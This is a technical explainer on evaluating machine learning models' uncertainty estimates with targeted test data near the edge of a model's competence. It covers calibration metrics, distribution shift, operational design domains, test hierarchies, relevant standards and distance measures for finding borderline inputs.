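# Choosing test data at the edge of a model's competence when evaluating its uncertainty estimates

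## Why a held-out test set says little about where confidence should drop

Many machine learning models return an output for each input, such as a class label, along with an *uncertainty estimate*, a number that indicates how far a user should trust that output. *Confidence* is high when uncertainty is low. Engineers build systems that act on these estimates. *Tailored Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Learning Systems* (Sicking, Akila et al., 2022) gives two examples of what practitioners ask for. A medical system should not mark out the structures in a computed tomography image unless it is 99.5% certain of them. A camera system in a factory should send doubtful products to a human inspector and pass the rest without human inspection, so that fewer than 1 in 10,000 products leave the plant with a defect.

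If a system acts only when it is confident, a test has to show whether its confidence falls on inputs where its answers become unreliable, and whether it falls far enough to stop the system from acting. Developers usually measure average performance on a *held-out test set*, which comes from the same source as the training data but isn't used for training. Such a set contains few inputs near the limits of what the model learned, and few dangerous situations. A *targeted test set* consists of inputs chosen because they lie near or beyond those limits, or because an error on them is dangerous.

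### A classifier with two possible answers

*Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu, 2026) describes a toy case in which a network sorts photographs into vehicles and animals. The network is trained on airplanes, automobiles, birds and cats, then shown a ship and a deer. It correctly classifies the ship as a vehicle, but it also classifies the deer as a vehicle, with the same confidence.

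The network can have two reasons to be uncertain. Some photographs are so dark that the shape in them could be a cat or a car, and no amount of further training data would settle which. This uncertainty, which comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, is called *aleatoric*. The network also has reason to be uncertain about a sharp photograph of a deer if it has never seen one, even though any person could name the animal. Manchingal (2025), in *Epistemic Deep Learning*, traces this *epistemic* uncertainty to limited, biased or incomplete training data. The distinction matters for testing because, as Sicking and colleagues note, most methods that read uncertainty directly off a network's output aim at the aleatoric kind. There is no strong reason to expect their estimates to reflect the network's unfamiliarity with deer.

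A new photograph of a cat is *in-distribution* (ID), an input of the kind the network learned from. Inputs from a different distribution are *out-of-distribution* (OOD). A cat in thick fog is an example of *covariate shift*, because the picture looks different but one of the two answers is still right. A mushroom is an example of *semantic shift*, because the network was never taught its class and both answers are wrong. OOD inputs also differ in their distance from the training data. A mushroom on a lawn in daylight looks much like the training photographs and is *near-OOD*, while a chest X-ray is *far-OOD*. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026), a study of models for satellite images, treats distance as a spectrum from near (the same scenes behind cloud) to far (a distinctly different sensor or region).

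The deer and the ship don't quite fit this scheme. Su and colleagues point out that the right answer is still one of the available answers, as under covariate shift, but that the change is in what the picture shows and barely in how it looks. Both examples count as covariate shift under the definitions above.

### Four measures and their blind spots

*Calibration* is agreement between stated confidence and the observed rate of correct answers. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard summary of it, the *expected calibration error* (ECE). The tester sorts all inputs into *B* groups by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each group, and averages the gaps:

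$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(b)-\mathrm{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of inputs in group *b* and *N* is the number in the test set. Using fifteen groups of equal width is common. For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues also describe the maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any group.

ECE shows only whether confidence is about right on average. A model that returned its overall accuracy as its confidence on every input would have a perfect ECE of zero, yet its confidence would not help anyone tell a good answer from a bad one. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) uses ECE only as a secondary check for this reason. A similar case appears among the 16 image encoders that Lehmann and colleagues compared. A baseline of random, untrained filters reached an accuracy of only 0.739, against about 0.84 for the others, yet its ECE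 of 0.039 was practically the same as theirs. ECE also depends on where the group boundaries fall and is sensitive on small test sets, as Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) warn in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*

*Negative log-likelihood* (NLL) needs no groups. Write $q_i$ for the probability that the model gave to the true label of input *i*. NLL is the average of the logarithms of these probabilities, with the sign reversed:

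$$\mathrm{NLL}=-\,\frac{\ln q_1+\ln q_2+\dots+\ln q_N}{N}$$

When there are two possible answers, a wrong answer at confidence 0.95 leaves 0.05 for the true label and gives an NLL of 3.0. The same mistake at confidence 0.60 gives 0.92. NLL therefore penalizes each confident mistake individually, which ECE cannot do. But it mixes accuracy with the quality of the uncertainty estimate, so a model can improve its score simply by getting more answers right. The Brier score, the mean squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the true label, has the same strength and drawback.

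*AUROC* is the probability that a score ranks a randomly drawn case from one set as more uncertain than a randomly drawn case from another. A score that ranks at chance gets 0.5. Researchers compute AUROC on two different pairs of sets, and the results are easy to confuse. Failure-detection AUROC compares wrong answers with right ones. Novelty-detection AUROC compares out-of-distribution inputs with in-distribution ones, whether or not the model answered them correctly. An out-of-distribution ship that the network correctly classifies as a vehicle should therefore receive low uncertainty for failure detection but high uncertainty for novelty detection. Both versions depend only on the order of the scores, so halving every confidence changes neither.

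In *selective prediction*, the model may decline to answer when its uncertainty is high. The tester reports the coverage (the share of inputs the model answers) and the error rate among those answers, either at one threshold or as a curve over all thresholds. Of the four, this comes closest to what a deployed system does, but the results still depend on the mix of inputs in the test set.

### One hundred inputs in ten thousand

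An invented example shows how much the mix can hide. The two-answer classifier runs on 10,000 held-out photographs, of which 100 are borderline.

| Inputs | Number | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9,900 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Borderline | 100 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| All | 10,000 | 0.9599 | 0.9564 | 0.0035 |

With fifteen equal-width confidence groups, all 10,000 photographs fall in the top one, which runs from about 0.933 to 1. ECE is therefore 0.0035, which most readers would call excellent, even though the model's confidence on the borderline photographs is 95% and its accuracy is 60%.

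Finer groups would not change the ECE. If the borderline photographs had a group of their own, the ECE would still be 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 0.35 = 0.0035, because that group has a weight of only 1%. The maximum calibration error would jump to 0.35, but only if the tester happened to draw a group boundary between 0.95 and 0.96.

The other measures do little better. NLL over the whole set is 0.179. It would have been 0.173 if the model had reported a confidence of 0.60 on the borderline photographs, matching its accuracy there, but a reader can't tell from 0.179 alone that the avoidable loss comes from those photographs. Failure-detection AUROC is 0.54, close to chance, mainly because the model gives every ordinary photograph the same confidence. Novelty-detection AUROC between borderline and ordinary photographs is a perfect 1.0, because every borderline photograph gets slightly lower confidence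 than every ordinary one. Yet a system that acts when confidence is above 0.90 acts on all hundred borderline photographs and gets 40 wrong. Each of these is a *confident error*, a wrong output with confidence above the threshold at which the system acts. The borderline photographs raise the overall error rate only from 4.00% to 4.36%.

Averages can also hide errors that are not rare at all. Take 1,000 inputs at confidence 0.80, and let the model be right on 95% of one half and 65% of the other. Accuracy over the group is exactly 0.80 and the gap is zero, although every input in it carries a confidence that is off by 0.15. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, state the point formally. Let *R* be the outcome (1 or 0) minus the confidence *f*(*X*) that the model gave to outcome 1. A calibration plot estimates

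$$\delta(f)=\mathbb{E}[R\mid f(X)=f],$$

the average over all inputs with the same confidence, whereas a user with a particular input *x* needs

$$\delta(x)=\mathbb{E}[R\mid X=x].$$

The first can be zero everywhere while the second is large and negative (overconfident) in one region and large and positive (underconfident) in another.

They then looked for such regions in twelve language models on four benchmarks (48 combinations) by learning a representation that places inputs with similar calibration errors close together. Cancellation was not rare, since in 18 combinations the calibration error in the worst region exceeded the overall figure by at least 0.06. In those 18, the worst region held 41% of the test examples on average. For one model on a dataset of human preferences, the obvious split into "helpful" and "harmless" prompts did not reveal these regions. All twelve were base models,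 without the later training that turns a language model into an assistant, so the frequencies could well differ for assistants.

When a held-out set's overall results hide a large region where confidence should drop, analysing the same data again with better groups can reveal it. This works poorly for a small region because the set contains too few examples from it. If 1% of photographs are borderline, for example, a held-out set of 1,000 would contain only about ten. Regrouping can't help at all when the set contains no inputs from the region.

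Su and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a widely used image network, to recognise 25 broad categories from images of 383 subtypes. They then tested it on new images of those subtypes and on images of 3,872 unseen subtypes from the same categories. On the unseen subtypes, accuracy fell from 91.0% to 60.7%, but mean confidence fell only from 93.4% to 82.3%. Expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 2.5 to 21.7 percentage points. A random held-out set drawn from the 383 training subtypes contains no unseen subtypes, so it would show only the 2.5-point error. Even if one image in a hundred had shown an unseen subtype, the ECE of the whole set could not have exceeded about 2.7 points.

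The held-out figure can also make a fix look more complete than it is. *Temperature scaling* divides a network's raw scores by one constant, which the developer fits on held-out data. In the same experiment, it reduced the ECE on familiar subtypes to 1.4 points, but the ECE on unseen subtypes was still 17.8 points.

A held-out test set is also a poor guide for choosing between models. Lehmann and colleagues ranked their 16 encoders by ECE on clean satellite images and again under simulated cloud, at the middle of five severities. The two rankings had a correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.07, so the order on clean images barely predicted the order under cloud. A single correlation across 16 encoders is imprecise, and simulated cloud is not real cloud, but the correlation also fell as sensor noise and motion blur became more severe. Roschewitz and colleagues studied real changes, such as new scanners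 and new locations, on eight image tasks. On five of them, the methods with the best calibration under shift tended to have worse calibration on ID data. A developer who picks the method with the lowest held-out ECE may therefore miss the one that is best calibrated under shift.

### Two tests with different data

Sicking and colleagues propose a framework for deriving uncertainty tests from an application's requirements. They note that these tests differ from performance tests in both their metrics and their data selection, "by putting a focus on transitions to out-of-data or safety-critical scenarios". People often adopt a new metric, such as ECE, but compute it on the same random split. Changing the data has a larger effect, including on what the labels mean and what conclusions the results can support.

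A held-out test set is drawn at random. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, write the assumption behind this kind of testing as $P_{tr}(X,Y)=P_{te}(X,Y)$, meaning that training and test data come from the same distribution of inputs and labels. A random split makes this true by construction, so it cannot show what happens when the assumption is false. Yu and colleagues stress that no model can generalise to data that bear no resemblance to its training data, so the designer of a targeted test must choose which kinds of shift to test and how large to make them.

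The choice of test data affects how good a network's uncertainty estimates appear. When Su and colleagues degraded familiar images with noise, blur and similar effects until ResNet-50 lost as much accuracy as it did on the unseen subtypes, its confidence dropped by 18.6 points, compared with 10.8 for the unseen subtypes. A test using only degraded images would have considerably overstated how much the network's confidence falls when its accuracy does.

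Each label in a held-out set gives the right answer, so a prediction is either right or wrong. In a targeted set, this holds for the foggy cat and the deer, but not for the mushroom. Every answer the model can give for the mushroom is wrong, so accuracy is always zero and the only behaviour worth testing is whether confidence drops. It also fails for the dark photograph that one annotator calls a cat and another calls a car. Low accuracy on that photograph isn't the model's fault, and the best it can do is report a confidence near 0.5. For safety-critical inputs, the label also needs to include how much harm a wrong answer would do. Combining all these kinds of input into a single accuracy figure makes that figure meaningless.

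Held-out testing reports one average over all inputs. A targeted test reports results separately for each *stratum*, or group of test inputs, such as ordinary, borderline or safety-critical ones. For each stratum, it gives the share of confident errors and the mean confidence minus accuracy, keeping the sign so that overconfidence shows as a positive number. Yu and colleagues find that image datasets with under-represented subgroups usually come with a score for the worst group, while datasets for transfer to new domains are mostly evaluated by average performance over all test data. Averaging over a targeted set can hide the results on borderline inputs, just as it can in a held-out set.

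The permitted conclusions follow from one line of probability. If *k* runs over the strata, then

$$P(\text{confident error})=\sum_k P(k)\,P(\text{confident error}\mid k).$$

A held-out test estimates the left-hand side for one particular set of shares *P*(*k*), while a targeted test estimates the last factor for each stratum. In the invented example, where the system acts when confidence is above 0.90, the sum is 0.99 × 0.04 + 0.01 × 0.40, or 4.4%. If the camera moves to a place where 30% of photographs are borderline, the sum rises to 14.8%, even though the model is unchanged. The held-out figure no longer applies there, but the 40% still does, as long as the borderline photographs are of the same sort.

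### Is a chosen sample biased?

A test set picked by hand to include difficult inputs is a biased sample for estimating average performance. If a model scores 60% on a hundred borderline photographs, it is a mistake to report that as the model's overall accuracy. But a targeted test is meant to measure how the model behaves on a particular kind of input, so its inputs need only represent that kind, or stratum. Random sampling is still useful within each stratum. To estimate average performance, the tester must weight the result for each stratum by its share of actual use, which has to be estimated from other data.

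The objection holds when test data are selected using the model's answers. In the example, the model is perfectly calibrated on the 9,900 ordinary photographs, so at confidence 0.96 it gets 396 of them wrong. A test set of only those 396 would show 96% confidence and zero accuracy, but the selection alone creates that gap. Selecting by the input alone, such as photographs taken at dusk or subtypes absent from training, avoids this problem. Collections of known failures have other uses, but a calibration gap computed on one is meaningless.

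A targeted test set can't replace the held-out one either. A model that reports low confidence on every input passes any test made only of inputs that warrant low confidence, but it would be useless in a factory because it would send every product to the inspector. Lehmann and colleagues found a milder form of this problem when they replaced the final layer of their classifiers with a Gaussian process, a statistical model with uncertainty built in. Under heavy cloud, the Gaussian process had roughly half the calibration error of the ordinary layer, at similar accuracy. On clean images its error was three times as large, about 0.108 against 0.036, which a test set of only cloudy images would not have shown.

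## Deciding where confidence should drop and what counts as a pass

Before seeing any results, a team must define the strata of a targeted test by deciding on which inputs the uncertainty estimate should be reliable. It must also decide how a reliable estimate would behave on those inputs and what score is good enough. A team that makes these decisions afterwards can excuse almost any failure by declaring the input out of scope.

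Sicking and colleagues describe a five-step procedure. Developers record what the application requires of the uncertainty estimate, turn those requirements into measurable criteria, choose a method of producing the estimate, decide how deeply to test each criterion, and build and run the tests. Every step except the choice of method affects the test data.

### Two domains

Engineers call the conditions for which they build a system its *operational design domain*. Sicking and colleagues define two such domains for a model. The *performance domain* is the set of conditions under which the model should give correct outputs. The *uncertainty domain* is the set under which its uncertainty estimate should be reliable. The uncertainty domain is usually larger, because an estimate that is reliable only where the model works can't be used to detect when the model has stopped working.

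Take a camera system that detects pedestrians for a car. Its developers might write down limits like these (the numbers are invented):

| Dimension | Performance domain | Uncertainty domain |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the pedestrian | Up to 60 m | Up to 100 m |
| Light | Daylight and lit streets | Any, including unlit roads at night |
| Share of the body hidden | Up to 50% | Up to 90% |

A detector that misses a pedestrian at 80 m doesn't violate its performance requirement, but if it also reports with 99% confidence that the road is empty, its uncertainty estimate has failed. Sicking and colleagues concentrate on epistemic uncertainty in cases like this, which fall outside the performance domain but inside the uncertainty domain. Outside the uncertainty domain, such as when mud covers the lens, the detector isn't expected to give a useful confidence, and another component has to catch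 the problem.

The table describes a domain by setting limits on dimensions that people can name and measure. A team can also describe a domain by collecting concrete cases and sorting them into inside, outside and borderline. Sicking and colleagues recommend doing both, because comparing them exposes mistakes in the limits. For example, the collection might contain a picture of a child lying on the road, 20 m away in full daylight, with nothing blocking the view. This picture is inside the performance domain by every limit in the table. If the team files it as borderline because the training images show people upright, then posture is missing from the table. A mismatch can also show that a limit is in the wrong place, for instance if the team considers a person behind a low wall an ordinary case but the wall hides 55% of the body.

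Combinations are harder to check than single limits. Ten dimensions with four values each give 4¹⁰ combinations, just over a million, and no test set will contain them all. In *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, Sahu and Carlan (2024) use a weaker requirement called *k*-projection coverage, which for *k* = 2 requires only that every pair of values occur together somewhere in the data. Ten dimensions form 45 pairs, each with 16 combinations of values, so there are 720 pairs of values to cover. Since one image covers 45 of them, a few dozen well-chosen images can be enough. Software can suggest which combinations to add, but some will be unlikely, such as sunshine with snow and a rainbow, so Sahu and Carlan filter the suggestions by how likely the combination is in real life and how hard it is to obtain.

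Even full coverage of the named dimensions leaves gaps, because images also differ in ways that have no name. A network can process two images very differently even when they match on every listed dimension. Sicking and colleagues accept that any description of such a domain is approximate, incomplete and sometimes contradictory. It is therefore worth keeping the collection of cases after the limits are settled and adding to it whenever an unforeseen case comes up.

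### The right behaviour for each kind of input

Knowing that an input lies near the edge of the performance domain isn't enough to determine how confident the model should be. The classifier that sorts photographs into vehicles and animals shows why.

| Kind of input | Example | Right behaviour | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift, accuracy falls | Cats in thick fog | Confidence falls as far as accuracy | Confidence stays high |
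| Covariate shift, accuracy holds | Ships, if the network usually gets them right | Confidence stays high | Confidence drops (a false alarm) |
| Semantic shift | A mushroom | The model declines to answer | Any confident answer |
| Ambiguity | A shape too dark to identify as a cat or a car | Confidence near 0.5, with high aleatoric uncertainty | Confidence in either answer |

Under covariate shift, confidence should follow accuracy. If the network correctly classifies 94% of foggy photographs, a mean confidence of 0.70 on them may look cautious, but it is too low. The tester therefore can't set the right confidence in advance, but can set the permitted gap between confidence and accuracy. Checking that gap requires labels and a group of similar inputs, because a correct answer on a single photograph could be luck.

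The second row of the table is open to dispute. Sicking and colleagues say that an uncertainty estimate may have to detect inputs that are structurally different from the training data, so that an automated vehicle can stop safely. For that job, confidence should drop on an unfamiliar street even if the vehicle detects everything on it. The case for stopping is that nobody has evidence of how the model performs outside its performance domain, and good results on one unfamiliar street may not carry over to the next. However, a vehicle that stops on every unfamiliar street is of little use, and a targeted test can supply the missing evidence. When the model stays accurate on unfamiliar inputs, a single confidence score can't be both low to signal unfamiliarity and high to reflect accuracy. The designers have to choose one, or have the system report confidence and a separate novelty flag and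 test each against its own criterion.

Similarly, 0.5 is the best available confidence for the dark photograph and, if the classifier has no way to decline, for the mushroom too. Giving both the same confidence is harmless if the system reacts to both in the same way, say by calling a human. But more training data help with epistemic uncertainty, whereas high aleatoric uncertainty may call for a better camera or a different task. A team that wants to act on this difference has to test whether the model reports the two kinds separately and correctly. Sicking and colleagues warn that the distinction is often unclear in practice, because the training data are sparse samples from an enormous space of possible inputs.

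When a model returns more than one label per input, its designers can state how they expect uncertainty to vary within the output. Sicking and colleagues give several such expectations for driving. Uncertainty about a pedestrian should grow with the share of the body that is hidden. When a model assigns every pixel to an object, uncertainty should be similar across the pixels of one object, rise near its outline, and be high wherever the model has overlooked something. In video, uncertainty should change at about the same rate as the scene. These expectations are useful because some can be tested without agreeing on an exact confidence. For example, a tester can check that uncertainty rises as a person disappears behind a parked van.

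### Turning a requirement into a criterion

Requirements are usually first written as sentences. Sicking and colleagues turn each quantitative requirement into a triple of a data specification, a quality measure and a threshold, and one requirement may need several triples. In one of their examples, a car should overtake a cyclist only if it is highly certain of keeping at least one metre away. The data specification for this requirement includes at least one cyclist in every image, a focus on short distances between cyclist and car, and mostly urban roads, though country roads also matter. It describes the inputs in words, and the developers choose actual datasets later.

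The choice of measure depends on what the system does with the estimate. An estimate that only feeds a log for later analysis can be judged on average. One that triggers braking has to be right in individual critical situations, and Sicking and colleagues note that a slight bias towards too much uncertainty may even be welcome there as a safety margin. Measures differ in how they treat such a bias. When a model predicts a quantity such as the distance to a cyclist, its uncertainty estimate is often a standard deviation σ, and the negative log-likelihood of a prediction with error *e* is, apart from a constant,

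$$\ln\sigma+\frac{e^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

Negative log-likelihood is a stricter measure of overconfidence than calibration error, which treats overconfidence and underconfidence roughly alike. If the error is 20 cm, a model that states σ = 5 cm scores 6.1 worse than one that states 20 cm, while a model that states 80 cm scores only 0.9 worse. But a threshold for negative log-likelihood is hard to set because the score also depends on how accurate the model is. Where only the worst cases matter, Sicking and colleagues suggest measures such as the expected tail loss, which describes how bad the extreme cases are.

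The threshold for a pass depends on how the model will be used. A gambler who wins 50.1% of even bets may make money, as Sicking and colleagues point out, whereas a safety-critical system that works in 99.9% of situations still needs a fallback for the other one in a thousand. They also advise having experts from different fields write the criteria independently, then asking whether a model could meet every criterion and still fail to achieve the requirement's purpose. For example, a model can meet a limit on confident errors by declining every input, so a limit on needless refusals is also needed.

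### A pedestrian detector within braking distance

Sicking and colleagues mention the requirement that uncertainty estimates be well calibrated for pedestrians within a vehicle's braking distance, but they don't work it out. The following invented numbers show what it takes to complete the triple.

Stopping distance depends on speed and road surface. At 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), a car with a half-second reaction time covers 6.9 m before it starts to brake. On a dry road, with a deceleration of 6 m/s², it needs another 16.1 m and stops after 23 m. On a wet road, with 4 m/s², it stops after 31 m. If the detector recognises a pedestrian only within that distance, the car can't stop in time, so the data specification should cover pedestrians somewhat further away, say up to 40 m.

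The test images have to come from streets chosen by location, light and weather, with and without people, so that posters, shop mannequins and reflections in windows appear as often as they do in traffic. If every scene were chosen because it contains a pedestrian, and few of the things that cause false reports were present, a larger share of the reports than usual would be real pedestrians, and a well-calibrated detector would look underconfident. Missed pedestrians need a second triple, because a detector reports no confidence for a person it overlooks.

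| | Calibration of reports | Missed pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| Data | All reported pedestrians within 40 m, on streets chosen by location, light and weather | All encounters with a pedestrian who is visible in the car's path at 40 m |
| Measure | Mean confidence minus the share of reports that are real pedestrians, per stratum | Share of encounters in which no report on that person reaches 0.30 before the distance is down to 31 m |
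| Threshold | Between −0.02 and +0.10 | At most 1 in 1,000 |

Suppose the car ignores reports with a confidence below 0.30. If reports with a confidence of 0.20 turn out to be real pedestrians 60% of the time, the gap is −0.40 and the detector is underconfident. Its low confidence that a pedestrian is there amounts to far too much confidence that the road is clear, so the car drives towards people. Negative gaps are therefore the dangerous ones for this detector, and the permitted range is narrower on that side. The tester should also compute the gap separately for reports above and below 0.30, because otherwise overconfidence on posters could cancel out underconfidence on people.

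The limit of 1 in 1,000 comes from a chain of assumptions. If the manufacturer tolerates one collision from a missed pedestrian per 10 million km, and the car meets a pedestrian in its path once every 1,000 km, there are 10,000 encounters for each tolerated collision. If one miss in ten ends in a collision, because the other nine times the pedestrian steps back or another sensor reacts, ten misses are tolerable. If one miss in two ends in a collision, only two are tolerable, and the limit for the same detector becomes 1 in 5,000. Sicking and colleagues call this translation from the whole vehicle down to one network "inevitably qualitative", and anyone who judges such a test should ask to see the assumptions as well as the threshold.

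### Four levels of testing

For each criterion, Sicking and colleagues choose how far to go through a hierarchy of tests. The first level is *technical tests*, where the content of the inputs hardly matters. These tests check, for example, whether the system rejects a negative uncertainty value from an earlier component, how long the estimate takes to compute, and whether a fixed random seed makes the estimate repeatable.

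*Global tests* measure average quality over the whole uncertainty domain. Inside the performance domain, the tester can reuse the data from ordinary performance tests and should check that adding the uncertainty estimate hasn't made the model less accurate. Outside it, the tester needs shifted data. One option is to add noise and blur, which imitate faulty measurements. Another is StreetHazards, a simulated dataset that places objects such as sheep and airplanes in traffic scenes. The tester can also run a model trained in simulation on real images. An estimate that fails these tests is usually not worth testing further, but passing them reveals little about how it performs in individual dangerous situations.

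*Subset and point-wise tests* look at those situations, and this is where most targeted data belong. Sicking and colleagues arrange the ways of selecting them in a two-by-two table:

| | Follows the distribution of the data | Searches or curates |
|---|---|---|
| Needs no named properties | Select by output uncertainty | Search guided by the quality of the uncertainty estimate |
| Uses named properties | Vary one meaningful dimension | Compile critical scenarios |

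Selecting by output uncertainty takes the least work because it only requires sorting existing test data. The tester looks at the extremes, such as the 1% of inputs with the worst negative log-likelihood. Expected calibration error can't be used for this sorting because it is defined for groups of inputs, not single ones. Because this method selects inputs using the model's errors, the worst 1% can show what the failures have in common but can't be used to measure calibration. Sorting only by the model's stated uncertainty avoids this problem.

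Varying one dimension, such as a pedestrian's distance, shows where the estimate stops working and allows a direct comparison with the limits of the uncertainty domain. This requires richly labelled recordings or a simulator, and simulated images differ from real ones. Sicking and colleagues vary only one dimension at a time to keep the number of cases manageable, so they cannot test dangerous combinations. Scenarios compiled by experts or from crash records cover some of these combinations. Search needs no labels for the properties of a scene and can find weaknesses that nobody thought to name, but it creates its test data while it runs, so the designers can specify only the search settings in advance.

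*Complementary tests* are any other tests the application needs. Examples include combining the other methods, such as looking for extreme errors within a set of critical scenarios, and checking whether uncertainty estimates are equally good for different groups of people.

Running the levels in this order exposes serious defects early and with little effort. Each test ends in a pass or a fail, and Sicking and colleagues allow two ways to combine the results into a verdict. Under the strict rule, every criterion must pass, while the looser rule weighs the tests against each other. Because the looser rule lets an evaluator choose weights that offset an inconvenient failure, the weights, like the thresholds, should be fixed before the tests run. Sicking and colleagues also recommend repeating a test with different random seeds to see whether the verdict changes, and they suggest hiding at least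 some of the test cases from the developers, who might otherwise tune the model to them.

### No experiment behind the framework

Sicking and colleagues propose a framework but report no experiments. They don't apply the five steps to a model or give a complete triple with a number in it. It is therefore unclear from their work whether two teams would draw similar limits for the same system, whether the tests find more defects than a random sample that takes the same effort, or whether an estimate that passes works well in use. The framework is supported only by reasoning. The reasoning is strong for keeping the two domains apart and for writing down all parts of the triple, since a test that lacks one of them has no clear result. It is weaker for the particular hierarchy, since many other arrangements would also be sensible.

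Sahu and Carlan tested a related process. They define a good test set as one that uses problematic inputs to uncover a system's defects. Their process starts with an existing test set and a chosen measure of data quality, such as coverage of combinations. It adds data until the measure reaches its target and checks whether the model's performance drops. They applied it to a stop-sign recogniser and to a network that marks railway tracks in images, and both performed worse on the extended test sets. These results are weaker evidence than they appear, because the process treats a drop in performance as the sign that new data are good and filters the data accordingly, so a lower final score is partly built in. They also measured errors such as missed stop signs, so their results don't show whether the same process would find failures in confidence estimates.

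### Standards and law

Developers of driving or medical systems who look for limits and thresholds in a standard will find more help with what to document than with which inputs to choose. ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, requires datasets that approximate the real world well, but according to Sahu and Carlan it gives no practical guidance on how to collect them. Such a dataset would also contain few borderline inputs, for the same reason that a held-out set does.

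The newer ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), comes closer. It has separate clauses on deriving safety requirements to manage uncertainty, refining the definition of the input space, and designing metrics and thresholds, which correspond closely to the parts of a triple. It also has a clause on analysing datasets for safety. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) builds on this standard to turn general properties of datasets into measurable requirements that engineers can trace to a safety goal. It describes test subsets that cover different operating domains, and it cites a review of driving datasets which found that capturing out-of-distribution events takes a dedicated collection effort. A developer who relies on ordinary recordings should therefore expect to find few such events.

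The German standards institute DIN covers uncertainty and test data in separate documents. DIN SPEC 92005 (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2024) has clauses on calibration, overconfidence and the detection of out-of-distribution inputs, but none specifically on choosing test data. DIN SPEC 92007 (*Artificial intelligence*, 2026) covers test datasets, with clauses on the operational design domain, foreseeable operating conditions, edge and corner cases, and keeping test data separate from system development. Safety engineers sometimes go further and have an independent team gather verification data that over-represent difficult but realistic conditions. These data usually stay inside the performance domain, so they test its edge but not the band beyond it.

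Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be suitably accurate and robust, but it doesn't specify test data at the limits of a system's domain. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that the duties for high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028. *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, September 2025), a white paper from the certification company TÜV Austria, said that the Act gave only broad guidelines and that no detailed scheme for assessing conformity existed yet.

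Their own audit catalogue requires a precise statistical definition of the application domain, minimum performance requirements based on risk, and a statistical test on independent samples from that domain. These requirements resemble the triple, and inadequate domain definitions are among the common faults they have found in audits. But if the developer defines the application domain as the performance domain, independent samples from it will contain nothing from the band where confidence should drop. To test the uncertainty estimate, the developer then also has to define the uncertainty domain and sample from it separately.

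## Measuring distance from the training data and splitting by it

A team can often find borderline inputs in data it already has, either among unlabelled recordings or in the training data. Yu and colleagues point out that, unlike a random split, a split meant to produce a particular shift requires testers to work out how to create and describe that shift. A numerical distance from the training data helps with both. Testers can use it to rank new inputs and label the most unfamiliar ones, or to decide which existing data to hold back from training.

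A team that ranks new inputs by their distance from the training data can test the finished model on them. Holding back some of the training data instead requires training another model without it, so the result applies to the training method and only indirectly to the model the team will deploy.

### Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour distance

Testers usually measure distance between *feature vectors*, the lists of numbers that a network computes from its inputs at one of its inner layers. Write *z* for the feature vector of a new input, and μ and Σ for the mean and covariance matrix of the feature vectors in a reference set, such as the training data. The *Mahalanobis distance* is

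$$M(z)=\sqrt{(z-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)}.$$

It measures how far *z* lies from the mean, relative to how much the reference data vary in that direction. Take two uncorrelated features with mean zero and variances 4 and 0.25. Then

$$M(4,0)=\sqrt{\tfrac{16}{4}+\tfrac{0}{0.25}}=2,\qquad M(0,2)=\sqrt{\tfrac{0}{4}+\tfrac{4}{0.25}}=4.$$

In Euclidean distance, (4, 0) is twice as far from the mean as (0, 2). The Mahalanobis distance reverses the order because the second feature has a standard deviation of 0.5, so a value of 2 is four standard deviations from the mean. If the features follow a normal distribution, about 13.5% of the reference data lie beyond a Mahalanobis distance of 2, and about 1 in 3,000 points lie beyond 4.

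The *nearest-neighbour distance* needs no mean or covariance. If $z_{(k)}$ is the *k*-th closest reference vector to *z*, then

$$d_k(z)=\lVert z-z_{(k)}\rVert .$$

With *k* = 1, a single odd training image can make an unfamiliar input look familiar, so testers often use a larger *k*. Some replace Euclidean distance with cosine distance, which compares only the directions of the two vectors.

Mahalanobis distance and nearest-neighbour distance can disagree badly when the data form clusters. Suppose half the training data lie close to −5 on a single feature and half close to +5. The mean is 0 and the standard deviation is about 5, so each training point has a Mahalanobis distance of about 1. An input at 0, where there are no training data, has a Mahalanobis distance of 0, which makes it look as typical as possible, but its nearest-neighbour distance is about 5. If the clusters are classes,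 measuring the distance to the nearest class mean solves the problem.

In *Uncertainty Measurement of Deep Learning System based on the Convex Hull of Training Sets*, Hwang and Shin (2024) use a third measure, distance from the *convex hull*, to choose inputs worth labelling. The convex hull is the smallest convex shape that contains all the training points. They divide an input's distance from the hull by the average distance between a training point and its nearest neighbour, and count the input as outside if the result is above 1. This finds inputs beyond the edge of the data, but an input in an empty region in the middle still counts as inside.

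### Whose features, which layer, which reference set

Each of these choices can change the ranking. If the reference set in the example had variances of 0.25 and 4 instead, perhaps because the team recorded it in another season, (4, 0) would be at distance 8 and (0, 2) at distance 1. The reference set should therefore represent everything the model learned from, including any pretraining data. *Evaluating generalizability of artificial intelligence models for molecular datasets* (Ektefaie, Shen and colleagues, 2024) studied a protein language model on five prediction tasks. The model coped better with unfamiliar sequences in tasks whose data more closely resembled its pretraining data (rank correlation 0.9). A protein missing from a task's training data may still be familiar to the model from pretraining.

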